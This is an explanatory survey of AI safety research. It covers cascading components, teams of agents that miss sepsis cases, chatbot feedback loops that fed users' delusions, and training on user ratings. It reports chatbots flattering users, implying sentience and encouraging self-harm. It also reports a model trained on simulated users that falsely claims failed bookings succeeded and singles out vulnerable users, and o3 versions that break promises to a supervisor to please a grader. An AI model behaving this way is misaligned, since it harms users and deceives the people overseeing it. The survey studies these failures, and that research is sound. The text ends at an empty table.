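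Dangerous knowledge is harder to classify. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the only way to ensure a model never assists a bioterrorist is to have it refuse all help with bioengineering, and that the hard part of making a biological weapon is the laboratory work. The filtering experiments by O'Brien and colleagues support O'Keefe on this point, because filtering changed the model itself and left its unrelated abilities intact. But the protection also depends on the product, since web search could restore some of the knowledge that the filter removed.

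Agents also weaken the phishing argument, which assumes that the model only writes an email. An agent that chooses the victims, builds the fake web page and sends the messages has much of the context that a model writing only the email lacks, and could reasonably refuse. An attacker can respond by splitting the job among several conversations, none of which contains the whole plan.

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety work. "Downstream" work assesses a system in its context of use, as engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather. Work on language models is usually "upstream", covering dangers that are not specific to one application, such as instructions for making bombs or a model's ability to evade human control. The ability to evade control is worth studying in the model itself because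 it would be worrying in almost any product, though the damage such a model could do would still depend on its tools and permissions.

For medical advice, both positions are partly right. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude overreliance on flawed advice from their argument and say that studying models makes sense there. Better answers would help, but Bean and colleagues' results show that people can use an accurate model and still be no better informed.

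Another option is to give the system the context it lacks. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes verifying users through their institution or through identity checks, so that a system could answer risky questions only for approved users. Users can easily fake information about themselves in a conversation. Verification makes faking harder, but safety then also depends on the organisation that does the verifying.

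### Cascades

A chatbot's reply may already depend on several organisations. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) uses "cascade" for the way effects build up as components pass their outputs to one another. The term "component cascade" describes this build-up technically, and "stakeholder cascade" describes it in terms of the different parties that control the components.

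Their main example is a mental-health chatbot a company provides for its staff. An employee types "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages, which mention project deadlines and late-night work. An outside AI service reads the combined text and classifies it as a mental-health crisis. This triggers a crisis plan, which an open-weight model uses to write a therapeutic reply. The employee's remark about a stressful day is now a high-priority case with a formal report on file.

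This can happen without any component malfunctioning. The database returned relevant messages, the service produced a cautious result, and the model followed the plan it received. The problem comes from how these behaviours combine, as with the rental cars on the ferry.

A hypothetical example shows why testing the parts separately could miss the problem. Suppose staff send 10,000 messages, of which 100 come from people in a real crisis. In tests on single messages, the outside service detects 90% of crises and wrongly flags 5% of other messages. The company should expect 90 correct reports and 9,900 × 0.05 = 495 false ones. Now suppose the added messages about deadlines make ordinary stress look worse and double the false-alarm rate to 10%. False reports rise to 990, and only 90 of 1,080 reports, or about 8%, concern a real crisis. The service's own test would not have revealed this, because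 it did not include the database.

Components can affect a reply by adding information, changing how the model behaves, personalising the answer, blocking part of it, or changing its format. Neumann and Singh point out that these effects may strengthen, weaken or cancel one another. For example, a model's developer might train it to recommend outside help to anyone in distress, while the employer instructs it, in the system prompt, to refer staff to an internal programme. The reply the employee sees would then depend on which of the two prevails.

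Neumann and Singh argue that usually no single party can see the whole chain, because each sees only the part it manages. In the workplace example, the employee sees a message and a reply, but not the old messages that the database added. The provider of the classification service may not know that its label leads to a formal report. The developer of the open-weight model may not know that the chatbot exists. The employer probably sees the most, but it cannot inspect how the outside service works. If the employee complained, each party might be able to show that its own part had worked as specified.

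Making the model open would help only a little, since the database and the classification service could remain closed. The chain also changes from one message to the next. If the service had found no crisis, the message would have taken another route, so an auditor who tried a few ordinary messages might never trigger the crisis plan. Agents are harder still to audit because they can choose their tools during a task.

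Neumann and Singh find that existing audits mostly test models alone, change one component while leaving the others fixed, or judge a finished application from outside. An audit of the application may detect a false report without revealing which combination of components produced it. They suggest tracing data and changes through each point where components interact. Control diagrams in safety engineering serve the same purpose.

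Weidinger and Isaac similarly divide responsibility for testing. They assign capability tests mainly to model developers, interaction tests mainly to the companies that build applications, and systemic tests mainly to outside parties. This division matches what each group can observe, but no group is clearly responsible for the connections between the three kinds of test.

Neumann and Singh offer an argument and an invented example but no measurements. They make a good case that separate tests can miss a harm, but their claim that unintended failures become "inevitable" in such systems is stronger than their evidence supports.

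### Teams of agents

Experiments have measured how teams of AI agents behave. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks and found that teams of individually well-behaved models could act less ethically than one model alone. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, used five of Anthropic's Claude models to investigate why.

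In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides whether to treat or discharge intensive-care patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They received 400 synthetic patient records to learn from, and the researchers tested the program on another 100, of which 28 were sepsis cases. The instructions set two goals: to catch at least 95% of the sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Catching 95% of 28 cases means treating at least 27 patients, so the lowest possible average cost is:

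(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

The goals therefore conflicted, and the agents had to decide how much safety to trade for savings. The researchers gave the task either to one agent or to a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. All nine agents used the same model. They ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, equivalent to missing 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

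Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. Social psychologists have studied it in bystanders to emergencies since the 1960s. A programmer agent responsible for one module might never run the whole program, or might see that the program misses sick patients and decide that fixing it is not its job. Another model, Sonnet 4.6, read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it.

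They then used regression, a statistical method, to estimate how much of the difference these behaviours explained. Across the five models, a single agent scored 0.241 higher than a team on a scale from 0 to 1. The advantage fell to 0.184 after they accounted for testing, to 0.168 after they added noticing harm, and to 0.039 after they added attempts to fix it. The three behaviours together account for:

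(0.241 − 0.039) ÷ 0.241 ≈ 84%

The figure may be somewhat too high because the model that labelled the transcripts already had the outcome of each run. Its instructions required a quotation as evidence for every behaviour, but the information that a program had missed many patients could still have influenced the labels.

Changes to the team's organisation are stronger evidence because the researchers controlled them. When the manager had to appoint one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, the team's score rose by about 26 points on average and testing and fixing became more common. A written safety specification raised the score by about 15 points but did not make testing more common, and it seems to have made the agents more cautious within their own modules. Using both raised the score by about 32 points, and only this combination reliably brought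 teams back to the level of a single agent.

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models.

The explanation is less convincing for the other programming task, in which agents built a news recommender that had to choose between attracting views and avoiding misinformation. Teams again did worse, but testing, noticing and fixing consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, Opus 4.7. In a third set of tasks, agents wrote consulting proposals. Opus 4.1 showed a clear gap in ethical quality there, and most of the newer models showed smaller ones.

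Srinivasan and colleagues chose their tasks because Shen and colleagues had already found gaps in them, so the results do not show how often teams of agents are less safe. They also treat the single agent's choice as the right one, although a hospital might prefer a different balance between cost and missed cases. An agent that stays within its assigned task is not always at fault, since an agent that exceeds its instructions can also cause harm.

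The results undermine the assumption that a team of agents will be as safe as a single agent tested alone. Even a test of a team on one task may not predict its behaviour on another. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models on the news recommender, at 3 points, and the largest on the sepsis task.

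## Feedback loops between a chatbot and its user

A conversation with a chatbot can go on for weeks, and each reply can change what the user writes next. If a user begins to believe something false and the replies keep supporting it, the belief may strengthen until the user acts on it and comes to harm. Researchers have studied this through case reports, equations, chat logs and usage statistics, and each method leaves out something that another covers.

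### Two reported cases

Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan, used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice. In May 2025 he began asking it about the idea that we live in a computer simulation, according to The Star's *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report. ChatGPT told him that his world "was built to contain you" (quoted in Longreads, 2025). Torres had no history of mental illness that might explain a break with reality. He came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe, took more ketamine on the chatbot's advice, and cut ties with his family, but he survived.

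Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter who lived near Toronto, had no such history either. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens* recounts that he spent 300 hours talking to ChatGPT over 21 days that same month, and became convinced that he had discovered a mathematical formula that could take down the internet and power a levitation beam. The conversation ran to more than a million words. Fortune (2025) reports that he gave up the belief with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

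The technology commentator John Gruber (2025) objected that the report on Torres gives plenty of evidence that ChatGPT fed his delusions but none that it caused them. He is right that nobody can know what would have happened to Torres without the chatbot. But an incident, as defined earlier, only requires that a system contributed to harm, and advice to take more ketamine could contribute to harm regardless of what started the delusion.

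The Human Line Project, a non-profit for people who report emotional harm from AI, had documented almost 300 cases by early 2026. Its list depends partly on people recognising themselves in the news. Michigan Public (2026) describes a man named James who was still trying to rescue his chatbot when he read about Brooks and realised the same thing had happened to him. He then contacted a support group Brooks had helped found.

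### The feedback hypothesis

The most influential early account of how such cases develop is *Technological folie à deux*, by a team of psychiatrists and AI researchers (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025). They argue that neither the chatbot's flaws nor the user's alone can explain these cases, and they propose a feedback loop. A user mentions a suspicion, and the chatbot supports it, because people rewarded agreement during its post-training. The user, like most people, gives extra weight to information that fits an existing belief, and so writes the next message with more confidence. The chatbot generates each reply from the whole conversation so far, so the more confident message pushes its next reply further in the same direction.

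The title refers to a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. Dohnány and colleagues mean only that a chatbot can act like someone who shares the user's delusion, not that it believes anything.

They expect the loop to be stronger in some people than in others. People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence. Socially anxious people may prefer a chatbot because it will not reject them, and may then see less of the friends and relatives who would have questioned the belief. Two members of the team had seen similar patterns in patients with emerging psychosis or mania at British clinics, though they accept that such cases do not establish causation.

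A simulation tested whether the loop could occur at all, with one copy of the language model GPT-4o-mini playing a user and another playing a chatbot. The "user" had a set level of paranoia and worried that colleagues had deliberately left them out of a lunch. The "chatbot" had one of six personas, which ranged from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. A third copy rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. Across 300 conversations of ten turns, paranoia in a user's message predicted paranoia in the chatbot's next message (a coefficient of 0.450), and the chatbot's paranoia predicted the user's (0.374). Both estimates control for each side's earlier paranoia.

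Judging by the first coefficient, GPT-4o-mini picks up paranoia from what it reads. We can learn little about people from the second, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the user's messages too. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge this and present the simulation as a proof of concept. They had also instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia, so some amplification was almost certain.

### A model of a perfectly rational user

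Researchers can also study the loop by replacing the user with a mathematical ideal. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a user who revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. If even such a user can become certain of something false, careless thinking cannot fully explain the real cases.

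The user is unsure about one question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the model the true answer is "safe". Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, which the model draws at random according to her current belief. If she is 60% confident that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 60% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately collects some relevant facts. In the simulations there are two, and each has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing away from it.
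3. The chatbot chooses what to tell her.
4. The user updates her belief and the next round begins.

The third step matters most. With probability π, called the sycophancy rate, the chatbot makes whichever claim will most increase the user's confidence in the opinion she has just stated, whether or not the claim is true. Otherwise, it picks one of its facts at random and reports it accurately. It is not designed to persuade her of either answer. Chandra and colleagues cite another group's measurements of π, which range from roughly 50% to 70% for leading models.

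The user in the basic version is naive, which means that she takes every message to be an honest, randomly chosen fact. It is easiest to follow her belief as odds, the probability of the false answer divided by the probability of the true one. Bayes' rule then becomes:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this message if vaccines are dangerous ÷ chance of this message if they are safe)

A fact that points towards danger would turn up 3/5 of the time if vaccines were dangerous and 2/5 of the time if they were safe. Each message that supports the false answer, that vaccines are dangerous, therefore multiplies its odds by (3/5) ÷ (2/5) = 1.5, and each message against it divides them by 1.5.

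Suppose she starts at even odds. One confirming message raises her odds to 1.5, or 60% confidence that vaccines are dangerous. A second raises them to 2.25, or 69%, and after five she is at 88%. Eleven bring her to just under 99%, and the twelfth brings her to 99.2%. A contrary message cancels a confirming one, so she needs 12 more confirming messages than contrary ones to pass 99%.

Chandra and colleagues define a catastrophic delusional spiral as one in which the user becomes at least 99% confident of the false answer within 100 rounds. That threshold represents the confidence at which a person might act on the belief, for instance by cancelling a vaccination. They simulated 10,000 conversations at each of 11 sycophancy rates from 0 to 1.

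With a fully impartial chatbot, spirals were very rare. Only 40% of its messages point the wrong way, and the chance that these ever outnumber the others by 12 is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%. The spiral rate rose with π and was already significantly higher at π = 0.1. It reached 50% at π = 1, because no information about the real world reaches the user and she is equally likely to become certain of either answer.

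The loop comes from the model's rules. The table gives the chance, calculated from those rules, that the next message will support the false answer when π is 0.8. For example, at 60% confidence, the chance for the sycophantic chatbot that can invent claims is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56.

| User's confidence in the false answer | Impartial chatbot | Chatbot that invents claims at random | Sycophantic chatbot that can invent claims | Sycophantic chatbot limited to true facts |
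|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 48% | 48% | 40% |
| 60% | 40% | 48% | 56% | 44% |
| 90% | 40% | 48% | 80% | 55% |

When the chance is above 50%, her belief tends to move further from the truth. For the first two chatbots, the chance never exceeds 50%, and their messages do not depend on what she believes. The sycophantic ones give her more support as she becomes more confident. The randomly inventing chatbot, which Chandra and colleagues included as a control, also caused some spirals, but significantly fewer than the sycophantic one at every rate above zero, so false information was only part of the problem.

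### Truthful chatbots and warned users

Chandra and colleagues tested a sycophantic chatbot that could report only true facts but could choose which one to mention. Spirals were less common than when the chatbot could make things up, but still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot, even at π = 0.1. When the user says that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 1 − 0.6² = 64% chance that at least one of the two facts supports her, and the chatbot can mention that one.

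The example uses two facts for convenience, which probably overstates how much truthfulness would protect the user. With ten facts to choose from, at least one would support the false answer 99.4% of the time (1 − 0.6¹⁰). A real chatbot can draw on far more than ten, so it could mislead a naive user almost as much with true statements as with invented ones.

The other remedy is to warn users that the chatbot may be sycophantic. A warned user knows how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its messages, but not how often it is sycophantic. She begins by treating every sycophancy rate as equally likely, and learns about the chatbot and the vaccines together. The warning made spirals much rarer at every rate. They were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when the rate π was between 0.1 and 0.5, and became less common from 0.6 upwards, because heavy flattery is easy to detect.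 Combining the two remedies did not eliminate spirals either. A sycophantic chatbot that told only the truth misled warned users more often than one that invented facts, presumably because selected facts leave fewer signs of flattery.

The set-up limits the remaining danger to the warned user. All of her assumptions about the chatbot are correct, and someone whose assumptions are correct will rarely be 99% sure of a falsehood. Averaged over all the sycophancy rates she considers possible, at most about 1% of her conversations can reach a catastrophic spiral. The naive user has no such protection because she is wrong about the chatbot, even though she reasons perfectly from her assumptions. Ideal reasoners are therefore vulnerable, as claimed, but the dramatic results come from a reasoner with a badly mistaken assumption. Chandra and colleagues reply that small rates matter when a chatbot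 has many users, and quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who pointed out that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

Real users probably fall somewhere between the two. Torres and Brooks both came to suspect that ChatGPT was flattering them but continued anyway. Studies that Chandra and colleagues review found that some people become more sceptical when they notice sycophancy, while others accept it or even like it.

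The simulation cannot be used to estimate how many people will spiral, because the paper describes its settings as arbitrary but plausible. It reports that other settings change the overall rates but not the pattern. The even starting odds are the least realistic setting, since few people are undecided about whether they have found a formula that could take down the internet. A user who began at 1% would need 23 net confirmations to reach 99%, and at first would tell the chatbot the opposite almost every time. Real delusions may grow through a series of smaller, more believable steps, which a model with a single question cannot represent. The simulated user also has no friends, books or second chatbot to consult.

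Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, add outside evidence to a model of the same problem. They follow the logarithm of the odds, H, which is zero at even odds and positive when the user leans towards the delusion. For a user with no initial leaning, it changes over time like this:

dH/dt = aH − 2r sinh H

The first term is the feedback, which pushes the belief further in whatever direction it already leans. Its strength, a, is the chatbot's tendency to echo the user multiplied by the user's liking for flattery. The second term pulls the belief back towards even odds, with a strength that depends on r. Since sinh H is close to H when H is small and grows much faster than H when H is large, a slight suspicion fades if a is less than 2r and grows if a is greater. With r = 0.5 and a = 2, for example, the user's confidence rises to about 90% and stays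 there.

In this model, weak outside evidence barely moves a settled belief, but strong enough evidence removes the resting point and the belief reverses. Brooks's escape with help from Gemini fits that description, though a single case would fit many models. Ghosh and colleagues also suggest starting several fresh conversations that lean slightly in opposite directions to check whether the chatbot supports both.

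The two models differ on whether warning users stops the feedback loop. Ghosh and colleagues assume that it does, because they represent an informed user as someone with almost no liking for flattery. Chandra and colleagues let the user work out how far to trust the chatbot, and found that some risk remained. Neither team fitted its model to data from people, so the mathematics can't be used to determine which model is right.

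### Nineteen people's chat logs

For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from real chatbot conversations. The messages came from 19 people who reported psychological harm, or from their families. Some responded to a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o. One of the 19 users had died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

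The researchers read samples of the logs and wrote 28 codes for what a message might contain, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to have feelings. They then used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to score how well each code fitted each message, given the three messages before it.

By the paper's count, 15.5% of users' messages showed delusional thinking. In 21.2% of its messages, the chatbot implied that it was sentient, and in 37.5% it attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas. One reply told a user that an idea was the kind that becomes intellectual property worth billions. Most chatbot messages were sycophantic in some way, although the paper gives the share as more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another.

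These percentages depend on how well Gemini applied the codes. The researchers labelled 560 messages themselves, and Gemini's agreement with their majority verdict was moderate (a kappa of 0.566), not much lower than their agreement with one another (0.613). But agreement varied by code, and for the code about chatbots overstating their abilities, Gemini's kappa was only 0.08, barely better than chance. Two researchers checked every message that Gemini had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of 81 for suicidal thoughts, but only 82 of 133 for violent thoughts.

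After a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. Its responses to violent thoughts look worse, but the paper gives two conflicting figures for how often the chatbot encouraged violence, 33.3% and 17%. The lower figure may be a mistake, since 16.7% is the share of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence.

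Some patterns are consistent with a feedback loop. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within its next three messages and 3.9 times as likely to imply that it was sentient. Conversations continued, on average, more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side as after other messages. Moore and colleagues describe these as correlations. The chatbot's romantic messages may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have written more romantic messages and stayed longer.

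The study's biggest gap is its lack of a comparison group. The researchers excluded logs with no sign of delusions and collected none from people who had come to no harm. They counted it as sycophancy when the chatbot restated what the user had said to signal understanding, which it did in 36.3% of its messages. Chatbots may do that just as often for people planning a holiday. Without logs from unharmed users, nobody can tell which of the 28 behaviours are more common in delusional conversations, let alone which make a delusion worse. Moore and colleagues therefore say that their codes describe these 19 cases and cannot be used to distinguish delusional conversations from others.

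### How common such conversations are

Only the companies that run chatbots can count how often a problem occurs across all their users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic and academic researchers, used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It found severe "reality distortion potential" in 0.076% of them, or about 1,140 conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations among them.

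A conversation counts as severe if the chatbot confirms a delusional belief or gives the user fabricated information. Sharma and colleagues report that fabrication was one of the less common routes to distortion, and that the most common was sycophantic approval of what the user already believed. In some groups of conversations, the chatbot answered claims of persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED". In most groups, the distortion grew as the conversation went on, and the user typically actively sought it and built on it.

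The same study looked for signs that users had adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it, and found them in 0.048% of conversations. The researchers looked for these signs in conversations with moderate potential as well as severe, so dividing 0.048% by 0.076% does not give the share of severe conversations that did damage. They regard the 0.048% as a probable lower limit, since people who act on a false belief may never return to tell the chatbot. More than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a conversation it rated as severe could be one that a person would call moderate.

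OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Irina Raicu of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, so the estimate amounts to about 560,000 people a week.

OpenAI warned that when a condition is rare, even an accurate detector may flag more healthy people than sick ones, as in the workplace chatbot example. Much of the 0.07% could therefore be false alarms. The detector could also miss people, which would make the reported figure too low.

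The two companies' nearly identical figures measure different things. Anthropic counted conversations in which the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, while OpenAI counted users who showed symptoms, however the chatbot replied. Someone who has ten conversations a week has ten chances to appear in Anthropic's count.

Neither figure measures how often chatbots cause delusions. Some people experience psychosis or mania in any given week, and many of them now use ChatGPT. To estimate the chatbot's contribution, researchers would need to know how many of the 560,000 would have had the same symptoms without it, or with a less agreeable version.

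### Replaying conversations with newer models

Developers have changed their models since Torres and Brooks used ChatGPT. OpenAI said in the same October 2025 announcement that an update to GPT-5 had reduced unsatisfactory replies in difficult mental health conversations by an estimated 65%. Outside researchers have tested for such improvements by giving different models the same conversations.

The first tests used invented users. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 16 scripts, each with 12 user messages that moved from loneliness or curiosity to acting on a delusion. Another model rated each reply from 0, for challenging the delusion, to 2, for endorsing or elaborating on it. The average was 0.91, with individual models ranging from 0.26 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 1.34 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models did worse when the script only hinted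 at the delusion and the intended harm. This is troubling because real users will often not state either one plainly.

Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, replaced the scripts with excerpts from the chat logs of 18 people who had reported harm. They gave each model a real conversation up to one of the user's messages, collected its reply, and had another model judge the reply against 16 of the earlier codes. There were 589 different excerpts, most of them about 20 messages long.

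In the original conversations, 86.2% of the judgements for delusional behaviour were positive, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4. This comparison overstates the improvement because the researchers picked excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly, so almost any new reply would look better. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, but when the researchers ran it again on the same excerpts, its rate was only 50.3%. The fall from 50.3% to 15.6% is a fairer measure of progress between the two models.

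Newer and larger models did not reliably score better. GPT-4 Turbo scored 32.3%, better than the newer GPT-4o, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.1%, worse than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. More reasoning before the reply did not reliably help either. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since, so these scores no longer describe the best available models.

The effect of conversation length may still hold after the scores are out of date. With 350 earlier messages added before the excerpt, the rate at which the tested model failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Part of such an effect could come from bad replies in those earlier messages, since a model tends to continue patterns in the text. Moore and colleagues tried to account for this by controlling for earlier replies of the same kind, and found that 100 extra messages still raised delusional behaviour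 by about 4 percentage points. A safety test with short conversations would therefore underestimate the problem for someone like Brooks, whose conversation ran to a million words.

*DelusionEval* covers only the chatbot's half of the loop. The next user message always comes from the original log, regardless of the new model's reply. If GPT-5.4 had gently questioned Brooks's formula on the first day, he might have written something different on the second, or switched to a more agreeable chatbot.

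### Experiments with people

Studying the user's half of the loop requires human participants, and such studies are scarce. Dohnány and colleagues cite an experiment in which the emotional tone of a chatbot's replies influenced how people rated their own mood. They also cite a study using general-knowledge questions, in which people's beliefs shifted more if they saw the chatbot as intelligent, while seeing it as conscious mattered less. If that holds for delusions, a chatbot may mislead users even if they don't fall in love with it or think it is alive.

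Studies that follow people over time would help to establish whether heavy chatbot use comes before or after a user's problems. Dohnány and colleagues describe two such studies by OpenAI and MIT, one of them a randomised experiment, which found that heavy use was associated with loneliness, isolation and emotional dependence, mainly among the most isolated participants. Heavy use may have increased their loneliness or resulted from it. Loneliness is also very different from psychosis.

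A direct test would randomly assign people to a more or less sycophantic chatbot and count how many became delusional, but no ethics board should approve it. Researchers could instead use harmless beliefs, such as a wrong date for a historical event, and measure whether confidence grows from round to round as Chandra and colleagues predict. That would show whether the loop occurs in people at all, but not whether it can cause delusions as severe as those it seems to have caused in Torres. For severe cases, the best evidence would probably come from companies' records, if companies let independent researchers compare users who came to harm with similar users who did not. Moore and colleagues have asked companies to share anonymised data on harmful and borderline cases, which would supply the first group.

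## Feedback loops through training

Companies can train the next version of a chatbot on their records of conversations with earlier versions. The feedback loop then runs from one version to the next, through users' ratings or text that the earlier model wrote.

Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues published the general theory of such loops in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction can change what it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Each time the bank retrains its model, it fits data that the previous model helped to produce. Perdomo and colleagues proved that under certain conditions, including that people do not react too strongly to the model, repeated retraining eventually settles on a stable model that further retraining does not change. A stable model can still be a bad one,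 since the bank could keep charging a rate that serves everyone badly while the resulting defaults confirm its forecasts. Large neural networks do not meet the conditions of the proof, so it cannot be used to predict where a chatbot will settle.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one turn of the ratings loop. In post-training, OpenAI scores its model's replies with several reward signals at once. For a GPT-4o update that reached all users on 25 April 2025, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new model flattered people, fuelled their anger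 and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before launch:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Passed, but they looked mostly for harm by malicious users |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |

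None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. The trial with users relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had also used in training, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to pass. The testers' unease did not come from these ratings, but OpenAI overruled the testers because the users' response was positive. The company later called this the wrong decision.

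By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, to let behavioural problems block a launch even when metrics are good, and to consider letting volunteers try some models early. These measures should help OpenAI notice a sycophantic model before release, but they do not remove the feedback loop because none of them commits OpenAI to stop training on users' ratings. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post that reproduces OpenAI's first statement, includes the company's admission that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

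OpenAI already had a written rule against sycophancy, but it did not help much once training rewarded other behaviour. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, has a whole section on avoiding sycophancy.

The case is good evidence that ratings can push a model towards agreement, but it shows only one pass through the feedback loop, because OpenAI withdrew the update before it could train another model on the flattering one's ratings. OpenAI also changed several things at once, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the shift came from the thumbs-up signal. The rollback did not end the danger to users, since Torres and Brooks had their delusional conversations in May 2025, after OpenAI had restored the earlier version.

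### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the loop for several rounds in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers trained the model towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated ones, then collected new conversations with the updated model.

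Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model had to book a trip with a tool that always failed, but the simulated user could not see this. Admitting the error earned bad ratings, so the model learned to say the booking had succeeded. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement.

Having every simulated therapy user reward such replies was unrealistic, so the researchers reduced the share who did. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to recognise and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

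A made-up example shows why such a small group can be enough. Suppose 98% of users rate honest advice 1 and harmful encouragement 0, while the other 2% rate honest advice 0.2 and harmful encouragement 1. Giving everyone honest advice produces an average rating of 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.984, and giving everyone harmful encouragement produces 0.02. A model that can tell the groups apart and gives each what it prefers gets an average of 1. Training therefore favours targeting the 2%, but the average rises by only 0.016, and a company that watched the average would probably see this as a slight improvement.

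Williams and colleagues tried two fixes. They mixed in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training data, which did little to reduce harmful replies in the therapy setting. They also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. This stopped the model from lying about bookings, but it then learned to talk users out of travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Such discouragement is harder to detect than a false confirmation, which the traveller will eventually discover.

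Existing benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, including RealToxicityPrompts, mostly failed to detect the problem. The trained models often scored about the same as before training, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores did not differ at all. The added safety training improved the scores even though the therapy model remained harmful, so a developer who relied on these benchmarks would have thought the fix had worked.

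Williams and colleagues used only simulated users and wrote the instructions that made them reward harm. Their results show that a model can learn through training to identify people whose ratings reward harm, but not how many such people use chatbots, since the 2% is an assumption. The model was also given short descriptions of the simulated users' characters, although it still learned to target people when the descriptions did not mention gullibility. A commercial chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may have similar clues. Paid raters are harder to target individually, because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate its reply.

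### Siding with the grader

A model might also learn something broader than agreeing with people, which is to work out what the process scoring its output (the grader) rewards and do that. Researchers call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one act the same when the grader rewards good behaviour.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They took several versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single reinforcement learning run, before any safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented memos and articles in which the grader rewards finishing tasks at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained the other on documents in which these preferences were swapped. Each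 copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for its task. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise to finish the work.

| Version of o3 | Believes grader rewards finishing | Believes grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
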